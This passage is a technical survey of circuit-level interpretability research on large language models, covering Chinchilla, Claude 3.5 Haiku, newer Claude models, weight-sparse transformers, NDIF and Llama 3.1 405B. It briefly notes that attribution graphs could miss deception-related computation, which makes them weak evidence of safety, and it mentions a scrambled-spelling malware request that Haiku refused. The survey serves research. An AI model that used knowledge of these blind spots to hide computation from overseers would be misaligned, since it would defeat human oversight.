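Earlier "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the final token, where it changes the correct letter heads' queries. This resembles the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, in which S-inhibition heads change the name mover heads' queries.

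The team has only preliminary evidence for this earlier part of the circuit, and its diagram includes some connections it did not test. It also did not study how Chinchilla determines which answer is right, so the study explains only the last part of the process.

### Where the explanation fell short

The patching results only partly matched the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects (their effects on the answer through all routes). Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, or mixing activations from two prompts might have unintended effects.

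One content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, showed the opposite pattern. Its total effect was large because it works mainly through the correct-letter heads. The results for individual letters were harder to interpret and partly contradicted the other findings, perhaps because backup components took over when the team patched a single component.

The team also tried to find out what information the correct letter heads use. It was able to reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. In this space, the keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right letter. Four points measured from their average always fit in three dimensions, so the number is unsurprising, but the reduction left the team with a much smaller space to interpret.

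Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels. The team changed the prompts to test this:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory line | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | Patching the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
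| Numbers from 1 to 4 | Chinchilla did badly even without patching, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The explanation is therefore only partly right. The heads seem to combine general information about a label's position in the list with something specific to A, B, C and D. The team summarised how the heads work in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that this was a first approximation and would poorly predict the heads' behaviour on unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

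The work was also slow. Nanda, a co-author but not a main contributor, wrote in an informal summary that nothing "fundamentally broke at scale", but he called the project a "massive infra pain" and a "many month manual slog". The team had to redesign its code for large models, and it thanks colleagues for accommodating the changes to DeepMind's systems that the research required. Nanda came away mildly more optimistic about working on small models. He guessed that features are messy at every size, and experiments on small models give results much faster.

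The study is good evidence that researchers can use the standard methods to locate important components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but much weaker evidence that they can then explain what those components compute. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) later addressed part of this problem with a way to explain where attention heads attend in terms of features and add this information to attribution graphs.

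### Does the task still need 70 billion parameters?

Much smaller models can now answer multiple-choice questions. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studies this behaviour in Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Besides MMLU and another standard benchmark, it uses simple questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The answer is in the prompt, so the model only has to find the letter that matches it.

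The smallest model in which researchers appear to have found a multiple-choice circuit is Qwen2.5 0.5B. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested their benchmark's four models on similar colour questions and on the ARC science questions:

| Model | Colour questions | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 79% | 59% |
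| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 93% | 79% |

GPT-2 small scores below 25% because the models could generate any token, not just one of the four letters.

Mueller and colleagues measured how far a circuit's performance was from the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. A score of 0 is perfect. For the colour questions in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the best method scored 0.05, while randomly chosen circuits scored 0.73. This shows that the method found connections that matter, but not what each head does, which was a goal of the Chinchilla study.

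The 0.5B result also applies only to the colour questions. The benchmark includes a task for a model only if the model reaches at least 75% accuracy on it, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark. Qwen2.5 0.5B just misses that level on the easy science questions, so the smallest model with a circuit for those is Gemma 2 2B.

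Scores for such small models also depend heavily on the test format. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3 0.6B on the ARC challenge questions. Without further training, the model scored 28% with one method of extracting its answers and 32% with another. After fine-tuning with an added classifier, it scored 64%.

Qwen2.5 0.5B (2024) has 1/140 as many parameters as Chinchilla 70B (2022) and 1/14 as many as the Chinchilla model that failed. Relative to the Chinchilla family, the size needed to match an answer to its letter fell by a factor of at least 14 in about two years.

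Differences in training probably explain much of this, as Lieberum and colleagues' caveat would suggest. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested copies of Olmo 7B saved during training, all the same size, and found that accuracy on the colour questions rose from nearly random to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

*NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) reports a pattern like Chinchilla 7B's in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Early in training, the models did poorly at choosing between listed options, but gave the right answer a higher probability when they only had to complete a sentence. One of the 3-billion-parameter models began to score clearly higher on ordinary MMLU after about 180 billion tokens.

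Newer models may also have been trained on more multiple-choice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model can outscore another because it has had more exposure to the type of test, not because it is more capable. To confirm this for Chinchilla, researchers would need to count the multiple-choice questions in its training data, which DeepMind has not released.

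### Do small models use the same circuit?

The later studies agree with the broad account of Chinchilla but differ on details. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the main effect of patching to a single head in layer 24. A few heads in later layers raised the correct letter's logit. Olmo's MLPs raised the logits of all four letters about equally, whereas Chinchilla's MLPs favoured particular letters.

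When the answer choices were labeled with random letters, Olmo and Qwen2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct label only in later layers. If Chinchilla does something similar, that might help explain why its correct letter heads worked less well with random labels, but nobody has published a test of this.

Experiments on small models have also provided better evidence that list position matters. Mueller and colleagues replaced the part of the activations thought to encode the answer's position with its value from another prompt. If the answer was third in the other prompt, the model should now choose the third label in the original prompt, whatever that label is. When the replacement was made in the best layer, Gemma 2 2B chose the predicted label 88% of the time on the easy science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so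 84% of the time.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to read the answer choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B from their activations. The probes could read the position of the chosen answer as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could read its letter only close to the point where the model had to answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the early probes still identified the right position but not the right letter.

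Wong and colleagues found that Llama's activations mainly reflected the order of the options, while Qwen's also seemed to depend on the alphabetical order of the letters. The mixture of position and letter identity that complicated the Chinchilla study therefore appeared mainly in Qwen.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to study why misleading text can change a model's answer. In models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 3 families, a few "decision heads" copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasive text redirects their attention to the wrong one. The heads' outputs for the four options form a tetrahedron, much like the keys in Chinchilla. The paper distinguishes decision heads from Chinchilla's correct letter heads, but both kinds of head select an answer by attending to it.

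None of this shows that Chinchilla and the smaller models have identical circuits, and outside researchers cannot check because Chinchilla's weights are closed. But researchers can now study how language models match answers to letters without a 70-billion-parameter model. To study abilities that only the largest current models have, they must get access to one of those models or wait until smaller models have the same abilities.

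## Claude 3.5 Haiku: circuit tracing inside a production model

Anthropic's researchers can study the company's closed-weight models directly, and in March 2025 they published two papers on the circuits inside them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight production model Anthropic released in October 2024.

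Anthropic has not published Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameter count, so outsiders can compare it with other models only by capability, not by size. When Anthropic announced the model, it reported that Haiku beat Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks. That makes Haiku far more capable than GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 2B, though less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic already sold.

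### Building the replacement model

Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. At each layer, the transcoder calculates:

feature activity = JumpReLU(encoder · residual stream)

estimated MLP output = sum of what features in this and earlier layers write to it

The JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and real MLP outputs, plus the usual penalty on feature activity.

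Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes for Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. The largest compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training text | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

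Haiku's dictionary was three times as large but left nearly twice as much error. It probably also took a lot of compute to train. The same paper estimates that training a dictionary with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take 3,844 H100-hours for Gemma 2 9B. Haiku's dictionary had six times as many features and was trained on more than five times as many tokens. If Haiku were only as wide and deep as Gemma 2 9B, training its dictionary would take about 123,000 H100-hours by the same arithmetic.

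The simplest way to test a transcoder is to replace all the MLPs with it and run the model. For the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

For single prompts, the researchers therefore add back the errors and fix the attention weights. This guarantees that the output matches Haiku's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder works the same way as the MLPs it replaces.

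### Drawing the graph for one prompt

The researchers build a graph in five steps:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention weights and the transcoder's errors.
2. They create a node for each prompt token, each active feature at each position, each error and each likely next token.
3. Working backwards from the output, they calculate how much each node contributes directly to later ones.
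4. They score every node by its total influence on the output and remove the weakest nodes and connections.
5. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role.

For step 4, they ignore the signs of the connections and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. If one feature supplies half the input to a second, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the answer, that path has a strength of 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. If A is the table of rescaled connections, the total over paths of every length is:

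total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node with no strong direct connection to the answer can still score highly if it acts through others.

Researchers have to judge how much to prune. For one acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or deleted nodes, so partial explanations count towards it. A stricter score, based on unbroken explanations from the prompt to the output, can be much lower. In one example graph it was 0.61, compared with 0.80 for completeness.

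### Checking the graph against the original model

A graph is a hypothesis about Haiku until Lindsey and colleagues test it in the original model. They usually suppress a group of features by setting their activity to a negative multiple of its original value, then check whether other features and the output change as expected from the graph. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results, so they could not adjust the labels and groups to fit.

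In these tests, the researchers hold the changed values in place over a range of layers, so the direct effects within that range match the graph automatically. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence because they aren't guaranteed. The researchers also typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful result more likely.

In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features matter to each other. In a separate test, they made the same change in the replacement and original models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The two models diverged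 further with each layer, so a graph is more reliable for a short step than for a long chain of steps.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known finding from Haiku concerns how it writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one word at a time could write most of the line and then pick a final word that rhymes and makes sense, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

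Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation. They traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. The route ran as follows:

1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with that sound.
2. At the line break, the rhyme features activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
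3. When the model reaches the end of the second line, the "rabbit" feature activates others that raise the logit of "rabbit".

A second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the planned ending seemed to influence the words leading up to it as well as the last word.

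The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku rewrote the line to end in "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. They also suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break, which is strong evidence that the plan is stored there.

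To see whether the result applied to other poems, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25. Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time, and often built a sensible sentence around it. For example, after a first line about falling rain, the "green" version continued "And all the world is wet and green".

Adding a plan shows that Haiku can use one, but not how often it makes one itself. The suppression test is better evidence that Haiku makes its own plans, but it covers only one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may have improvised. The evidence supports the claim that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but doesn't establish how often.

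### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the success rate is hard to quantify. They published only successful cases, and even those explain a small part of what the model does. The case studies therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but they are not a representative sample of its behaviour.

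Attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that was active at the correct option, but did not show how Haiku determined that the option was correct. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study had examined what makes attention heads attend to the right letter, which Anthropic's newer method took as given. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand to find three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Kamath and colleagues later addressed this weakness in their work on attention.

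Tracing can also fail because of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Since error nodes have no inputs, they could not trace the refusal back to the request.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names such as Michael Jordan. To explain why the model answers a question about Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

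Many features are also more specific than their labels suggest. On twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no feature was active every time. The researchers therefore group similar features by hand, which takes time and makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

These gaps limit the method's usefulness for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that it would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search for deception that found nothing would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

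### Newer Claude models

In July 2026 Anthropic published results from newer and more capable models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that the model is inclined to produce at some point, even if it does not produce them next:

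word scores = unembedding matrix · rescaled(J · activation)

J is a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The method needs one such matrix per layer and no trained dictionary, so it takes far less preparation than circuit tracing.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, swapping the unstated intermediate step produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

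The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6". To test this, the team compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has worked out the answer.

The lens also gave new evidence of planning, similar to the earlier finding but from a different method and in a newer Claude model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

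This is feature work with causal tests rather than circuit discovery. Gurnee and colleagues show which concepts the model uses, and sometimes in what order, but do not trace the components that compute them. They say they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the set the lens can read. The lens also works best for concepts with one-token names, and its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. These results therefore give less detail about mechanism in the newer Claude models than the 2025 graphs gave for Haiku.

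### Company teams that choose small models

Companies with access to large models also study small ones. Ameisen and colleagues developed much of their method on the 18-layer model, and ran the acronym example and many of the measurements on it. This model had been trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

Some results from the small model carried over to Haiku. Both models add two-digit numbers by running several calculations in parallel. For 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit, 5, and another estimates that the sum is near 92. Together they give 95. The structure was the same in both models, though the patterns were clearer in Haiku and the small model did much better when the prompt began with "calc:".

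Other results depended on the larger model. Lindsey and colleagues measured how often the same features responded to a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. A study of the smaller model alone would have underestimated how often Haiku uses the same features for different languages.

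OpenAI has trained small models specifically to make their circuits easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, object that circuits built from feature dictionaries may partly reflect the dictionary instead of the model. They avoid dictionaries by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

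The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

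The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark. Removing the few parts in such a circuit badly damaged performance, while keeping only those parts preserved it.

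Gao and colleagues used another circuit to correctly predict a failure they had not seen before, which is unusually good evidence for a circuit. To decide how many brackets to close at the end of a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did close too few, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

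This is full circuit work, but it applies only to small models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to explain an existing one completely. They hope to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for the same patterns in larger models. In early experiments, they trained sparse models to mirror small ordinary ones and could then use the sparse model to change the ordinary one's behaviour.

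OpenAI released the weights and circuits, so others can build on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares one of Gao and colleagues' models with Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. It finds that a substantial fraction of the sparse model's non-zero weights have an identifiable role on their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Since its Chinchilla study, Google DeepMind has also worked on open-weight models. It tested AtP* on Pythia and built the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3. The dictionaries are for studying features, though their transcoders also let others trace circuits. Anyone can repeat experiments on Pythia or Gemma, which is a strong reason to choose them even when a company has larger models of its own.

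### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published interactive versions of its Haiku graphs, with examples of text that activate each feature. Readers can check whether a label fits those examples and whether a simplified diagram leaves out an important path. They cannot build a graph for a new prompt, repeat an intervention or train another dictionary to see whether the same features appear. They also cannot examine the three-quarters of prompts for which the method gave no satisfying explanation.

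Outside researchers can try the same method on open-weight models, which is why Anthropic supported an open-source version two months later. Researchers have since found a two-step reasoning path from Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B and studied planning in Qwen3. Outsiders have also begun applying the Jacobian lens to open models. Neuronpedia hosts the lens's readings for such models, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, reproduces a small example on one.

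Such replications show that the methods work outside Anthropic and that other models have similar mechanisms, but they do not confirm the claims about Claude. If another team found no rhyme planning in an open model, Haiku might still plan its rhymes, because the two models differ in training and ability.

Outsiders could test a proposed circuit in a closed model if the circuit predicted a surprising mistake, as OpenAI's bracket circuit did. They would need only ordinary customer access to check whether the model made that mistake. A correct prediction would not prove the circuit was right, since a different mechanism might cause the same mistake, but a wrong prediction would count against it.

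They can also ask the developer to run more tests. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the 2026 paper, including two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This kind of review can improve a study before publication, but it relies on the company to run the experiments and report the results.

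Developers usually cite competition and safety when they withhold details of their models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both reasons for not disclosing the model's size, design or training data. The concerns are stronger for weights. A competitor with the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and anyone who had them could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

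A feature dictionary is less sensitive than the weights, but the dimensions of a cross-layer transcoder still show how many layers the model has and how long its vectors are. An outsider could use these figures to roughly estimate the model's size. Anthropic's publications avoid giving this information. *Circuit Tracing* gives layer numbers for the small model's sample features but only "first", "mid" and "final" for Haiku's, and Gurnee and colleagues give layers as percentages of the model's depth.

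Publishing only the dictionary would also limit what outsiders could check. They could calculate some of the direct connections between features, because these depend only on the dictionary. But many such connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Finding the ones that matter requires the model's activations on real text.

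## Llama 3.1 405B: university research on shared hardware

Unlike Claude, Llama 3.1 405B has public weights, which Meta published in July 2024. Few university groups, however, have a machine large enough to run it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets many research groups share the same hardware. The computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. Northeastern University set up NDIF with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

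### How an experiment runs on NDIF

Researchers normally run their patching code on the machine that holds the model. The NNsight library separates the two. It turns the researcher's code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations to carry out and the points where they connect to the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the":

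1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token, and marks the model's output as a value to save.
2. NNsight records these operations as a graph without running them. The graph has "getters", which copy values out of the model, and "setters", which write values into it.
3. A single setting in the code, "remote=True", sends the graph to NDIF.
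4. NDIF runs the prompt through a copy of the model that is already loaded. When the computation reaches the chosen MLP, the server overwrites the three neurons and lets the later layers carry on.
5. The server sends back the saved output. The model now completes the sentence with "lie".

For activation patching, a getter copies a value from the clean run and a setter writes it into the corrupted run. NNsight can also compute gradients for attribution patching. The main restriction is that the graph cannot contain a loop, so a value from a late layer cannot change an earlier layer in the same run.

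NDIF keeps one copy of each model for all users to share. For Llama 3.1 405B, it splits the weights across several GPUs, applies the intervention to all the parts and gathers the results. Sharing works because users can't change the model's parameters and the server accepts only operations on an approved list. A researcher who wants to test a different weight can simulate the change within the graph. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model.

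Running the experiment next to the model also avoids large data transfers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of length 16,384. At two bytes per number, the residual stream for a 1,000-token prompt comes to:

126 · 16,384 · 2 · 1,000 = 4.1 billion bytes, or 4.1 GB

A typical patching experiment needs only a logit difference, which is a single number. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals had to send vectors to the user for editing and back. Their test network carried about 60 MB per second, so sending the 4.1 GB above would have taken more than a minute.

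### Speed compared with self-hosting

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with running models on a machine with four H100 GPUs reserved for one user. They used Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and patched a batch of 32 IOI prompts. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the reserved machine but was negligible on NDIF, where communication added a roughly constant delay to each request. NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

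Much of that saving probably comes from not having to load the model, but a researcher with a reserved machine loads it only once per session. In a separate test on the same hardware, Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds to load and a third of a second to patch one batch. Loading took about as long as patching 18 batches, which is little for someone who plans to run thousands. The tests also didn't measure how long users wait when the service is busy.

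None of the benchmarked models needed NDIF, since even the 66-billion-parameter one fits on two 80 GB cards. Most groups have no machine of their own that can run a 405-billion-parameter model, so the comparison with self-hosting hardly matters at that size.

### What the service offers in 2026

In June 2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40 GPUs each. It described Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which apparently means that NDIF loads them on request.

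Memory would explain the difference. Each H200 has 141 GB, according to NCSA's *Delta*, so the eight together have 1,128 GB. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek R1 takes about 671 GB at 8-bit precision, the format its developer released it in. The machine can hold either model but not both, so people who want to study different large models have to take turns.

NDIF first offered access to the 405B model as a pilot and took applications until the end of 2024. In October 2025 it opened Workbench, a web application for looking inside the model without writing code. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF tracks individual usage to share capacity fairly, but its access rules do not list a fixed quota.

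The home page doesn't give the number of active users either. According to the page, the project's Discord server has more than 1,200 members, and more than 110 papers have used NDIF or NNsight. Many of those papers may have used only the software, on the researchers' own machines. NDIF separately lists 32 papers that used the service, and that list is probably a better guide to what the shared hardware has contributed.

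Other shared services host larger models but do not let researchers see inside them. The National Research Platform (NRP), which the National Science Foundation also supports, is one example. In May 2026, NRP's *Available Models* listed a Kimi model with a trillion parameters and GLM-5 with 744 billion. Researchers reach these models through the same kind of interface that OpenAI sells to its customers, according to UW–Madison Data Science's *National Research Platform (NRP)*. That interface alone is not enough for circuit work, even when the weights are public and the hardware is free.

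### How models track what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models keep track of what the characters in a story know. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question might be "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The containers are opaque, so if neither character can see the other's actions, Carla knows only what is in the cup. The right answer about the bottle is then "unknown". In a harder version, the story states who can see whom.

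Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models and studied the internal workings of the three that scored above 80% on both versions. The table gives results for those three and four others, all tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Neither sees the other | Story states who sees whom | Studied internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 72% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 31% | No |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96% | 91% | Yes |
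| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% | No |
| Olmo 2 32B | 81% | 68% | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 97% | Yes |

The task doesn't require 405 billion parameters, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on it, although two models about twice its size did not. The team ran the 14B and 70B models on two of its own 80 GB A100s and used NDIF only for the 405B model, which ran at 8-bit precision.

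Prakash and colleagues propose a mechanism with two stages, which they call lookbacks. As the model reads the story, it gives each character, container and drink an "ordering ID" that records whether it came first or second. It stores the IDs of Carla and the cup at the word "coffee", alongside the drink's own ID. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their IDs to find the ID of the matching drink, "second drink". It then uses that ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

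To test the last stage, the team took a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer there is "tea", the first drink. They copied the residual stream at the final token of this second story into the same position in the original one, one layer at a time, in Llama 3 70B:

| Layers patched (of 80) | New answer to the original question | What the copied vector seems to contain |
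|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

"Beer" was the wrong answer to both stories. The result makes sense if the copied vector pointed to the first drink, which was tea in the second story but beer in the original. The model would then look up the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

Beer is also the only other drink in the original story, so a patch that merely disrupted "coffee" might sometimes produce it. Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. The team swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. They predicted that the answer would stay the same, because the swap would change both the stored IDs and the ones the question uses, so the two would still match, and it mostly did. When the team held the stored IDs fixed so that the two no longer matched, the answer changed to the other drink, again as predicted.

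For stories that say who can see whom, the team found signs of a third lookback. In the 70B model, patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question changed it in layers after 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This fits a lookup that needs matching information in both places. The team suspects that the lookup retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, but cannot confirm this from stories with only two characters.

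This is strong causal evidence about how information moves through the model, but it is less detailed than the IOI circuit. The patches replace whole residual stream vectors, or a learned part of them, so they show at which layer and token the model holds a piece of information but not which heads put it there. The team does look for matching heads in an appendix. The stories are short and templated, and the experiments use only those the model answered correctly. The team reports that the mechanism also appears on another set of belief questions.

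Coarse patches are much more practical at this size. One experiment on the 70B model patches each of the 80 layers for 80 pairs of stories, which takes 6,400 runs. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers, so patching every head separately would take 16,128 runs for a single pair.

Most of the detailed results are for the 70B model, and the 405B results are in an appendix. NDIF let the team repeat its analysis on a model nearly six times as large, but the mechanism was already visible in models that fit on two GPUs.

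### Edge Pruning at 13 billion parameters

Some circuit-finding algorithms need far more memory than the model they run on. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues searched for circuits in CodeLlama 13B, a Llama model specialised for programming. The model has 3.88 million connections between its components, far too many for ACDC to test one by one.

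Edge Pruning tests them all together. It gives each connection a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the clean value gets through:

input to a component = sum over connections of [mask · clean value + (1 − mask) · corrupted value]

The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible to 0. The algorithm then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the connections whose masks are 1 form the circuit. Training the masks together lets the method account for connections that matter only in combination, which attribution patching misses because it scores each connection separately.

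The method exactly recovered the known circuits in the two compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. For a varied set of IOI sentences, it found a circuit in GPT-2 small that was as faithful as the next-best method's and had 2.65 times fewer connections.

Bhaskar and colleagues examined how CodeLlama evaluates expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They found one circuit for prompts that explain the task and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each kept about 0.04% of the model's connections, or roughly 1,550, and performed as well as the full model, though researchers still have to work out what those connections compute. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its connections with the larger, and each worked well on the other's prompts, so the model seems to rely on much the same mechanism whether it gets instructions or examples.

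The Edge Pruning experiment on CodeLlama used 32 H100 GPUs with 2,560 GB of memory in total. That is nearly a hundred times the 26 GB that the model's parameters take at 16-bit precision, which would fit on one GPU. Edge Pruning needs extra memory because it keeps every component's output separate, instead of adding them into one residual stream, so that each connection can have its own mask. Some of the GPUs may have been used for speed, but their total memory is more than twice that of NDIF's H200 machine. Having Llama 3.1 405B loaded on that machine therefore does not make this kind of search possible on the model.

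Later researchers have also applied the method to small models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used a modified version on a GPT-2-style transformer trained for the study. It found that the circuits for two consecutive predictions shared no connections.

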